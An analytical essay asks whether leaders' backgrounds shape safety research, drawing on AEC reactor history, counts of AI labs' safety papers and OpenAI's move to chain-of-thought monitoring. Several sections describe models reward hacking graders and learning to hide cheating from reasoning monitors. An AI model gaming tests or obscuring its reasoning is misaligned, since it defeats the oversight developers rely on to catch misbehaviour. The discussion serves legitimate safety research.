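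Rickover's engineers tried to prevent accidents with excellent parts, strict quality control and backup systems. The AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho had traditionally relied heavily on its distance from any city, and its researchers sometimes tested reactors to destruction. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of the site's history, links Shaw's approach directly to his service under Rickover, whose beliefs about safety he fully shared.

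The two traditions clashed over an experiment called the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT. Power companies were ordering reactors much larger than any the AEC had demonstrated. If a cooling pipe broke in one of them, the fuel could melt unless an emergency system delivered water in time, and nobody had tested such a system in a large reactor. The Idaho researchers planned to build a small reactor, break a pipe, hold back the emergency water and study what happened as the fuel melted.

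Shaw thought good engineering could prevent such an accident, so he considered it a waste of money to study every stage of one. He stopped work on LOFT when it was about 10% complete and imposed much stricter quality standards. The standards were so high that suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps. Construction stopped entirely from May 1968 to October 1970. Researchers asked why an experiment designed to have an accident in a remote desert had to meet standards suited to protecting a submarine crew.

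Shaw's naval training is a plausible explanation for all this, but Idaho National Laboratory also describes an experience on the job that strengthened his belief in quality control. Soon after he took over, another Idaho reactor had a troubled start-up. Workers had ruined an expensive pipe by putting it under too much pressure, and had installed all the reactor's control drives backwards. Shaw was still citing the episode to Congress years later. Someone with a different background might have drawn the same lesson from it.

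The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, gives a more complicated account in its history of the period, *Containing the Atom* (1992). The book attributes the delays partly to poor management by the contractor, Phillips Petroleum. The AEC had also changed the experiment's purpose from watching an unchecked accident to testing the emergency cooling, and the reactor needed a new design. Shaw's division also had a scientific reason for its standards, because a faulty part could spoil the results.

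Shaw also moved safety funds to the breeder, a reactor his division was developing that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. Annual spending on safety research for light-water reactors, the water-cooled kind that power companies were buying, fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. According to the NRC, Shaw knew that important questions about these reactors were still open. But the AEC's commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw them wanted the breeder quickly and supported his choice. On this account, Shaw's budget reflected his superiors' priorities at least as much as his own training.

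Shaw's choice of reactor is also hard to explain with a simple theory that leaders favor the technology they know. He cut research on water-cooled reactors to pay for a sodium-cooled breeder, even though he had made his name with water-cooled reactors and the Navy had tried a sodium-cooled one in a submarine and replaced it. An observer in 1964 might have predicted that he would protect the water-cooled research.

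Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, still sees the Navy's influence, but in how Shaw worked rather than in which reactor he preferred. Rofer, a chemist whose division at Los Alamos closed during the reorganisation, argues that Shaw brought Rickover's narrow focus and chain of command to laboratories used to exploring many designs. The good record of naval reactors may also have convinced people that the safety problems of water-cooled reactors were solved. Rofer concedes that explaining why the AEC dropped its other projects would require archival research.

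Rofer may be right, but explanations like this are too easy to find afterwards. If Shaw had spent more on water-cooled reactors, his background would have explained that too. The link between his naval training and his insistence on quality control is more convincing, because anyone who knew how Rickover worked could have predicted it.

The research that Shaw had given a low priority soon became important. In late 1970, researchers in Idaho simulated a broken pipe with a small, electrically heated model reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of the water ran out through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, including a core only nine inches long, but the result cast doubt on the calculations behind the emergency systems. In June 1971 the AEC issued stricter interim rules, which Shaw considered too cautious. The AEC's chairman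 also asked for the return of money that the government's budget office had cut from safety research.

### How similar are these places to AI labs?

Like AI labs, the companies in Islam and Zein's study have investors, competitors and a chief executive above the researchers. But their leaders also had to run sales and finance. A chief scientist spends more time on research and may influence its direction more, though usually with less control over the budget. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, since companies file them on things they hope to profit from. And when a lab promotes its chief scientist from within, as OpenAI did with Pachocki, the leader's earlier work is partly the lab's own, much like the chip designer's patents.

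Max Planck directors are more like research leaders in that both are hired for their scientific work and expected to choose topics. But the directors have secure funding and unusual independence, whereas a company can dissolve a safety team, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team. The directors therefore show how a leader's specialty can affect research when few people can overrule the leader.

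Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other kinds of science. Life scientists mostly work in small, fairly independent groups, whereas research on the largest AI models needs expensive equipment that a few organisations control. Someone with a rival idea about how to train a frontier model may need permission from the leader whose approach they want to replace, while a biologist can apply for a grant. An AI lab's leader could therefore keep other approaches out more effectively than an eminent biologist could, and the leader's departure could make more difference.

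The AEC is the closest match in how it organised safety research. Its regulators needed results about the reactors they were licensing, but they had no research budget and depended on a division whose main job was to develop new reactors. OpenAI put research and safety under one vice-president, who may likewise have to weigh the safety of today's systems against work on the next ones. But the AEC was a government agency whose budget Congress oversaw, and it is a single case that people remember because it went badly.

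## How different are the labs' safety portfolios?

The AEC's spending on safety research is on the historical record, but AI labs rarely disclose how they divide staff or computing power among safety approaches, so researchers count papers to estimate what each lab works on. By that measure, the leading labs have a lot in common. The clearest difference is that Anthropic has published more mechanistic interpretability research than its rivals, though it is hard to say how much more.

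### Eighty papers from three labs

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach. The papers date from January 2022 to July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. They cover research on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if one of the labs had published it on its website or if the first author listed one of the labs as an affiliation. To find papers that weren't on the websites, the researchers searched a preprint server for titles containing certain safety terms. They gave each paper the category that fitted it best, usually after reading only the title and abstract.

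Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers. The largest category, with 31, was "enhancing human feedback", which includes RLHF and methods of scalable oversight, such as having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers, robustness 10 and safety evaluations 9. The other 11 covered smaller topics, such as unlearning, which means deliberately making a model worse at dangerous tasks. None of the 80 papers was about how to limit the damage a misaligned model could do.

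*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study by the think tank IAPS, attributes 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic, but its own table lists 19 such papers. The study's summary page still describes an earlier version, which had only 61 papers in total because of problems with the code, and the 17 may be left over from that version. If so, Anthropic produced between 12 (63%) and 14 (74%) of the 19 papers, depending on who wrote the two extra ones.

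Anthropic's large share of the interpretability papers doesn't seem to come from publishing more safety papers overall. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, counts 18 safety papers from Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), compared with 24 from Google DeepMind and 14 from OpenAI. Anthropic published about a third of the three labs' safety papers but well over half of those on interpretability. This comparison is rough because the safety and interpretability counts have different rules and cover different dates.

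Delaney and colleagues also seem to have missed some of Google DeepMind's interpretability research. In the comments on *IAPS*, a forum post about the study, a reader who knew this research estimated that about half was missing. Most of the missing papers had titles without the right search terms, and the company's website didn't link to them. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged the problem but didn't add the papers, because correcting the list for only one company would have been inconsistent. They had also counted Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" as a paper because Anthropic's website called it one, but had not counted some Google DeepMind blog posts that the reader thought were of a similar standard.

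If the seven interpretability papers that Anthropic didn't write were all from Google DeepMind, and the search missed seven more, Anthropic's share would be 12 of 26, or 46%. That is probably close to the lowest plausible figure, and still higher than Anthropic's share of safety papers overall. So the difference in emphasis was probably real, but smaller than it appears from the count of 12 of 17.

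### Newer counts

The Future of Life Institute's list of safety research runs to the end of May 2026 and extends an earlier list by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked the companies' safety practices. It includes only research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, so it leaves out papers on factual errors and the reports that companies publish about each new model. Since the start of 2023, Anthropic has published 46 such papers, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28. The three labs were almost level in 2024, with 11 or 12 each, but in 2025 Anthropic published 20 and the others 9 each. The index doesn't divide these totals by approach, so they don't show whether Anthropic still stands out for interpretability.

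The labs rank in a different order by number of conference papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and identified 2,328 as safety research. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of these, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. Anthropic comes last partly because conference counts leave out anything a lab publishes only on its own website.

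Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers. On the others, its researchers joined projects led elsewhere. A university professor may have chosen the topic of such a paper, so it may reveal little about the priorities of Google DeepMind's leaders. A count meant to measure those priorities should probably include only the papers a lab led.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the credit for a shared paper by each institution's share of the authors, so a lab with two of the four authors gets half a paper. It covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six US universities. Dividing the credit reduced the companies' total from 383 papers to 255.

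Strauss and colleagues found that the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They focused much less on problems that appear once people are using a system, such as biased decisions about patients or job applicants. Google DeepMind also did a noticeable amount of work on privacy and security. The more the companies' main interests overlap, the harder it is for predictions based on the strong claim to be more accurate than guessing the most common approach.

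Strauss and colleagues reused Delaney and colleagues' lists of papers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so their study doesn't independently confirm the 2024 one. Their data also seem to be missing OpenAI's best-known paper on RLHF, which had about 13,000 citations. One paper hardly affects a count of publications, but Strauss and colleagues also compared labs by citations, where it would have made a big difference.

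*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates the share of each lab's published research that concerns safety. Finke used a language model to judge this from the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. The share had risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. It had fallen at Anthropic, which Finke had not expected.

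Readers replied that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't searched. One also pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share regardless of how much safety research it does. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's safety papers rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. If Anthropic's safety share did fall over those years, the rest of its output must have grown faster. Finke suggests that the teams building products may have started to publish more.

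Even if this count were perfect, it would be of limited use for comparing labs with their leaders. Two labs could each devote 30% of their research to safety, with all of that safety work on interpretability at one lab and on RLHF at the other.

### What paper counts miss

Labs don't publish all their research, and Delaney and colleagues doubt that they hold back the same proportion of each kind. Interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, whereas a paper on robustness might teach attackers how to get past a model's defences. Publishing methods that make models more useful as well as safer, such as better versions of RLHF, can help competitors. Paper counts therefore probably exaggerate how much interpretability research the labs do compared with robustness research.

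Labs also change what they allow their researchers to publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI publications fell across many institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that the company was slowing its releases to stay ahead of competitors. They add that it had become responsible for Google's Gemini models and was no longer purely a research lab. Finke had heard from safety researchers there that permission to publish was harder to get. The Future of Life Institute's count for Google DeepMind fell from 13 safety papers in 2023 to 9 in 2025, but the company may have been doing as much safety research as before. If a lab tightened its publication rules around the time its leader changed, an observer could easily mistake the new rules for new research priorities.

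Some important safety work never becomes a paper. OpenAI now shares unfinished research on an alignment blog. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also uses a model to monitor all standard internal use of its AI coding agents, with access to the agents' full chains of thought. This monitoring is a large commitment to the approach that Pachocki called OpenAI's primary bet, but it would add at most one paper to a count of publications.

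Chain-of-thought monitoring is also hard to find in the existing categories, even though one of the biggest labs relies on it. Delaney and colleagues had no category for it. In the conference count, monitoring of every kind makes up 53 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about 2%.

Papers that fit two categories are also hard to classify. For example, OpenAI researchers trained one model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. This might help people supervise AI, but it might also count as making a model's reasoning easier to understand. The language model that Delaney and colleagues used to check their categories had put the paper under interpretability, but they chose human feedback. The reader who noticed the missing papers also thought Delaney and colleagues had stretched the human feedback category to include almost anything about aligning a model after its initial training.

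What counts as safety research also depends on the definition used. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified papers from ten conferences and put the robustness of narrow or already deployed systems under reliability, not safety. Decisions like this can change which approach looks most popular. In the count of three conferences, robustness was the largest area until interpretability overtook it in 2023, but the early years had so few safety papers (26 in 2020) that reclassifying a handful could have changed the order.

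The research within a category can also change. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, it would focus on partial methods that are useful now and measure its progress on practical test tasks. Anyone counting papers would still record both kinds of work as interpretability, but a leader who believed in the original project might see the change as a defeat, while one with a background in engineering might welcome it.

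Counting papers also treats them as equal. A commenter on *IAPS* called this crude because it doesn't account for the papers' quality. It doesn't account for their cost either. Training a large model several times to test a safety method can use far more computing power than analysing a small model, yet each project may produce one paper. The more expensive project is much better evidence of what a leader chose to spend money on.

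The number of people working on each approach would be a better measure than papers, but the available figures are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey of organisations in the field, estimates from company websites and similar sources that Anthropic had 40 full-time technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. If these estimates are right, OpenAI published as many safety papers as Google DeepMind in 2025 with half the staff, so papers are a poor guide to effort. The survey gives each organisation a single label, which is "interpretability" for Anthropic and "LLM safety" for OpenAI, and doesn't estimate how many people work on each approach within a lab.

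### Measuring a match

With good data on each lab's portfolio, you could compare it with its leader's earlier work using cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers resemble each other in their proportions. For three approaches, call the leader's earlier papers l₁, l₂ and l₃, and the lab's papers p₁, p₂ and p₃. Then:

match = (l₁p₁ + l₂p₂ + l₃p₃) / (√(l₁² + l₂² + l₃²) × √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃²))

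The result is 1 if the leader and the lab divide their papers in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no approach in common.

In an invented example, a leader wrote 8 papers on RLHF, 2 on scalable oversight and none on interpretability before taking the job. Lab A has published 6, 3 and 1 papers on these approaches, and lab B 2, 6 and 2. For lab A, the top of the formula is 8×6 + 2×3 + 0×1 = 54 and the bottom is √68 × √46, or about 55.9, so the match is about 0.97. For lab B, the top is 8×2 + 2×6 + 0×2 = 28 and the bottom is √68 × √44, or about 54.7, so the match is about 0.51. The leader's background resembles lab A's portfolio much more closely.

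The measure doesn't depend on the total number of papers a lab publishes. If lab A had published 60, 30 and 10 papers, its score would be the same. This makes the measure useful for comparing labs that publish very different amounts. It also means unpublished work affects the score only if the lab holds back a larger share of its work on some approaches than on others.

A lab can score high without its leader's background having shaped its portfolio. For example, a lab whose portfolio was exactly the average of A and B would score 0.80 with this leader, even if it had copied other labs. You would therefore need to check whether leaders match their own labs better than they match other labs.

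The score also depends heavily on how you classify the papers. Suppose two of lab B's six papers on scalable oversight could equally well count as RLHF. If you move them, lab B's match rises from 0.51 to 0.81. If you instead combine RLHF and scalable oversight, as Delaney and colleagues did, the leader has 10 papers in the combined category and none on interpretability, while lab A has 9 and 1, and lab B has 8 and 2. Lab A then scores 0.99 and lab B 0.97, so the difference between them almost disappears.

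Real leaders are harder to score than this invented one because much of their earlier work wasn't safety research. Amodei's work on GPT-3 doesn't belong to any of the safety approaches, and neither does Pachocki's on RLSlow. Before looking at the labs' portfolios, somebody has to decide which approach each technical field should lead to, for example that experience with reasoning models should lead to chain-of-thought monitoring. If they decided afterward, they could find a link for almost any leader, as with Shaw and his reactors.

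### Three labs are too few

Even with perfect measurements, a match could be a coincidence. To see how likely this is, you could add up the match scores of three leaders with their own labs, then do the same for every other way of pairing them. Three leaders and three labs can be paired in six ways (3 × 2 × 1), so if background made no difference, the real pairing would still have the highest total about 17% of the time.

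Researchers usually want the probability of getting a result by chance to be below 5%. Three labs are too few to meet that standard, however well their portfolios match their leaders' backgrounds. Four labs can be paired with their leaders in 24 ways, so the real pairing would rank as the best match by chance about 4% of the time. Five labs can be paired in 120 ways, which lowers the chance to less than 1%.

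It would be difficult to find five suitable labs. After the three largest publishers, the Future of Life Institute counts 9 safety papers from Meta and 4 from Alibaba, too few to give a reliable picture of either portfolio. It counts none from xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or the Chinese company Z.ai. A lab with no papers can't be scored, because the formula would divide by zero. These labs may still do safety work. The index credits Z.ai, for example, with building some safety research into its products.

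A coincidental match is even more likely if you can choose which leader to count. Suppose you test three labs using their chief executives, then their chief scientists, then their heads of research. If the three tests were independent, the chance that at least one would produce a perfect match by luck is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. This is another reason to decide which post matters before looking for a match.

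Nobody appears to have published a test like this for AI labs. Existing counts cover what the labs publish but not what their leaders worked on before. Even if someone ran the test on enough labs to rule out coincidence, selection could still explain the result.

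## Did OpenAI's safety bets change when its chief scientist changed?

Comparing three labs can't rule out coincidence, but we can also compare one lab under two leaders. Jakub Pachocki replaced Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024. Under Sutskever, the company's main new safety project studied how people could train AI much smarter than themselves. By 2026, Pachocki was calling chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet. The change of leader may explain this shift, but OpenAI's safety staff and technology changed at around the same time, and parts of the earlier plan survived.

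### Sutskever and the Superalignment team

Sutskever's field was deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He was one of the three creators of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made the field famous in 2012, and he co-founded OpenAI three years later.

Ilya Sutskever turned to safety late. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that he had made the control of superintelligence his "core research focus" and would lead a new team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. It described the task as "fundamentally a machine learning problem," as a deep-learning researcher might well see it, and invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply.

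But much of the plan came from Leike. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports that his existing team was already training AI with human feedback, training it to help people evaluate other AI, and training it to do alignment research. Most of that team moved into the new one. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike described Sutskever as "joining the team". The automated alignment researcher at the centre of the plan therefore predated the new team, and Leike's background is at least as relevant to it as Sutskever's.

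The plan separated training a model from checking the result. For training, the team would use AI to help people evaluate AI, and would study how models extend what they learn to tasks that people can't supervise. For checking, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests could detect them.

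### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

The team's best-known result came from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., December 2023), which Sutskever and Leike co-authored. People supervising a superhuman AI would be weaker than the system they were training, but nobody could study that directly because no such system existed, so the paper used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI.

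The researchers trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision. They then calculated how much of the gap the weakly supervised model had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

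Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels instead, it has recovered half the gap. If it only copied the supervisor, mistakes included, it would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The student might do more than copy its supervisor, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training text and may only need the supervisor's labels to show it which task to do. On 22 language tasks, students from the GPT-4 family nearly always outperformed their supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half the gap. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the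 typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Results on the other tasks were weaker. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing from the weakest supervisors. Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last, improved these results. The hardest task was predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, which is the job of the scoring model in RLHF. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to how labs train their products, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques.

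They also acknowledged that their experiment differed from the real problem. Large models were surprisingly bad at copying a small model's mistakes, but a superhuman AI would probably be very good at predicting what a human would say. To see how much this mattered, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could repeat it. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the extra reward for confidence, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

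Another difference is that the students had probably read text in which people did similar tasks well, whereas nobody has written down superhuman knowledge. Burns and colleagues tested this by having AlexNet label pictures for newer vision models that had been pretrained without labels. The students still recovered about half the gap. Later theoretical work confirmed some of the limits. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a poor supervisor restricts what the student can learn, and too much training on its labels makes the student pick up its errors.

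How models generalize beyond their training examples is a central question in deep learning, so the project suited Sutskever. But that fit isn't strong evidence of his influence, because nearly everything an AI lab does involves deep learning, and an observer could have found a similar link between his background and interpretability or robustness.

### Why the team closed

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all of whom spoke anonymously. They agreed that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

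According to one of them, nobody had defined the pledge. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. The team could also ask for extra computing power between quarterly budgets, but managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions.

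Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages grew worse after November 2023, though another said they had existed from the start. That month, Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

If the five are right, Sutskever's position in the company mattered a lot, for reasons that have little to do with his specialty. If the other source is right, even a chief scientist who had made safety his main research focus couldn't get the computing power his company had publicly promised. Either way, other executives controlled the computing power, so the 20% pledge is a poor guide to OpenAI's actual safety portfolio under Sutskever. The succession date is also misleading, because Sutskever had stopped directing the team about six months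 before Pachocki took over.

When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied by thanking him for his work and describing an approach to safety that relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. The Decoder, relaying a report by Vox, attributed several departures to a loss of trust in Altman. These accounts concern resources, trust and the company's priorities, and none describes a dispute over which technical approach to safety was best.

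The departures alone would probably have changed OpenAI's safety research, whoever its chief scientist was. Around half of the company's safety staff had left by August, according to Fortune (2024). Before the team closed, OpenAI had also fired two of the weak-to-strong paper's main authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*).

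### What Pachocki had worked on

Pachocki trained as a theoretical computer scientist. His CV from his postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard lists 12 papers on subjects such as networks, strings of text and optimization, but none on neural networks or AI safety. His doctoral thesis was about faster algorithms for convex optimization, or finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. He also won Google's international programming contest in 2012.

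Jakub Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017. According to his profile on the website The Org, he led research for the team that trained AI to play the video game Dota, then for a team working on reasoning, and later for one studying the science of deep learning. OpenAI trained the Dota system with reinforcement learning, which it later used to train its reasoning models. Pachocki worked on the first of these models in the RLSlow project.

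In May 2024, it would have been hard to predict from Pachocki's record that he would bet on chain-of-thought monitoring. Someone who had read only his papers might have expected him to look for mathematical proofs that a system is safe, while someone who knew about his work on Dota might have expected more work on RLHF. To predict monitoring, they would have needed to know about RLSlow, which OpenAI hadn't yet made public, and to work out what reasoning models would mean for safety. His background does fit monitoring, but because of that one recent project rather than the fields in which he made his name.

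### Why rewarding only results should leave the reasoning informative

Suppose a developer is training a reasoning model to repair faulty programs. The model writes its reasoning and then a program, and an automatic grader tests the program. If the program passes, training makes everything the model wrote more likely next time, including the reasoning. The grader checks only the program, so the reasoning is rewarded only for leading to a program that passes.

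Now suppose the model finds a trick that passes the tests without repairing anything, and its reasoning contains the words "Let's hack". The grader rewards the program, which teaches the model to cheat. But the training gives the model no reason to hide its plan, because hiding it wouldn't have earned a higher reward. A monitor can read the reasoning and alert the developer, who can fix the tests.

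The developer might instead deduct points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The model could avoid the deduction by fixing the program properly, or by using the same trick without mentioning it. If the fix is difficult, the trick is the easier way to get the full reward, so the penalty may remove the evidence of cheating without stopping it.

OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, investigated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites their work as evidence that models often state openly that they are exploiting a flaw, and that monitors can catch more misbehaviour by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone. It also cites their warning that training the reasoning directly could make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions.

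Pachocki compares monitoring a model's reasoning to mechanistic interpretability. In an April 2026 podcast interview, published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he pointed out that developers don't train the numbers inside a network to look good to an inspector, so those numbers may reveal what the model is really doing. The same is true of reasoning that nobody grades, which has the advantage of being in English.

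A model with no reason to hide a plan might still not write it down, so the argument also depends on how today's models work. A transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces. A long chain of reasoning won't fit in those layers, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. It learned to write from human text, so by default people can understand what it writes. Its written reasoning should therefore expose misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning, but a model could do something simple and harmful without writing down any reasoning.

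Rewarding only results has its own dangers. Nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning in readable English, and in earlier experiments models trained this way could drift away from it. Because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, training it to give pleasant answers may make the reasoning more pleasant too. Even using a monitor to find and fix flawed tests might, over many rounds of training, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

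The policy also means giving up a possible safety method. Grading each step of the reasoning, or process supervision, might teach models to reason more safely, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts that this could sometimes be worth some loss of monitorability. OpenAI had worked on process supervision under its previous chief scientist, Sutskever. He and Leike were among the co-authors of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), for which OpenAI researchers trained a model to judge every step of another model's solutions to math problems. Pachocki wanted to leave the reasoning alone so that people could learn from it, but a different leader might have tried to make it safe by grading it.

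### A bet that is getting weaker

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI saw the potential of monitoring models' reasoning while it was developing reasoning models, and had since tried not to supervise that reasoning. He attributed the method's decline partly to models' growing ability to manipulate their reasoning or do without it, and partly to the way they now work. The first reasoning models mostly thought and then answered, while newer ones mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is becoming harder to keep the reasoning separate from the text they supervise.

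Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that also have access to the network's internals. If this works, OpenAI's main way of checking its models would move closer to interpretability without any change of chief scientist. He helped build reasoning models, so he is well placed to notice when reading their reasoning stops being reliable. His frankness resembles Boudreau and colleagues' finding that grant evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own work.

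### What changed and what continued

Monitoring and weak-to-strong generalization address different problems, so Pachocki's phrase "primary bet" doesn't mean that the first replaced the second. Burns and colleagues were studying how to train a model that people can't reliably supervise, while Pachocki was talking about checking whether training has worked. A fair comparison would cover what the lab planned under each leader for both training and checking.

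OpenAI's preferred way of checking its models did change. In the Superalignment announcement, OpenAI proposed automated searches for bad behaviour and for problems inside the network, and didn't mention reading a model's reasoning. Three years later, it put reading the reasoning first. This is the best evidence from the succession that a leader influences safety priorities, because the change was toward the new chief scientist's recent work.

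OpenAI's safety bets on training changed less. Pachocki calls generalization "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment". In the April interview he said that OpenAI was investing heavily in how models fall back on their original training in new situations. Burns and colleagues on the Superalignment team had worked on a similar problem, hoping to draw out what a model had already learned, though the experiments may be quite different.

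The idea of an automated alignment researcher also lasted under two leaders with different backgrounds. Leike's team had the idea before Sutskever joined them, and Pachocki wrote in 2026 that one of the company's main goals was to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. OpenAI was aiming for a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

This evidence doesn't show how much of OpenAI's safety work changed, because OpenAI hasn't published the share of its staff or computing power that went to each approach in 2023 or in 2026. A chief scientist can describe the main bet differently in an essay while most researchers continue similar work.

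### Did the chief scientist or the staff propose it?

Pachocki says the idea dates from when he and his colleagues saw that reasoning models worked, and he usually says "we" when he describes it. He claims a more personal role in the decision to hide the reasoning in o1-preview. He said there had been "some internal discussion", but that he felt strongly about protecting the reasoning from training pressure and didn't want to consider releasing the model any other way.

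This is Pachocki's own account, given more than a year and a half later. OpenAI did mention monitoring when it released the model in September 2024, so he didn't invent the reason afterwards, but it also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage. Rivals can train their own models on visible reasoning, and Pachocki agrees that preventing this was another reason to hide it. OpenAI might have made the same choice under a chief scientist with no interest in monitoring.

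Staff led most of the published research. Bowen Baker was the first author of the 2025 paper on misbehaviour and a senior author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose two lead authors worked outside OpenAI at the time. Pachocki co-authored both papers. Baker had also been a main author of the weak-to-strong paper, whose acknowledgements list Pachocki for technical advice. Baker therefore worked on the best-known safety project under each chief scientist, and the two leaders had colleagues in common before the succession.

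Baker's move to monitoring may reflect a new leader's influence, or he may have seen for himself that reasoning models had made something new possible. The author list doesn't show which, because a lead author may be carrying out a manager's idea, and a chief scientist may be listed because he gave the project computing power.

Managers decide who stays to work on a project, no matter who proposed it. OpenAI fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, according to Woo and Palazzolo. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. Their dismissals show management's power over safety staff, but they are not evidence of how a chief scientist's specialty affects safety work. The reported reason was leaking, not a disagreement about research methods, and Sutskever was still chief scientist.

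### Would another chief scientist have made the same bet?

A change in technology, the arrival of reasoning models, made monitoring possible. Before then, training pushed a language model's written reasoning, like any other output, to look helpful and harmless. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) described the opportunity as partly luck, since models might have reasoned in a form that people can't read. Any lab that built similar models had the same opportunity, and others have used it. For example, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's own test of whether people can follow a model's reasoning.

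Sutskever might have supported monitoring too. He endorsed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025, while running another company, Safe Superintelligence. Endorsing a paper takes much less effort than running a research programme, so this doesn't show that he would have made monitoring OpenAI's primary bet. Still, his endorsement shows that a researcher could see the value of monitoring without Pachocki's background.

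Pachocki more plausibly influenced how strictly OpenAI avoided supervising its models' reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models tended to be easier to monitor than the other developers' models they tested, at least on tasks without tools and with each model reasoning as hard as its public interface allowed. Leaving the reasoning unsupervised could explain this result, but so could other differences in training, and OpenAI designed the tests itself.

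The order of events makes it even harder to credit Pachocki's background. The RLSlow results came in mid-2023, at about the time OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and while Sutskever was still chief scientist. OpenAI was therefore already developing reasoning models when it promoted Pachocki, who had helped build them. The models' success may have led both to his promotion and to the bet on monitoring. In that case, his background would match OpenAI's safety priorities even if he had done nothing to change those priorities.

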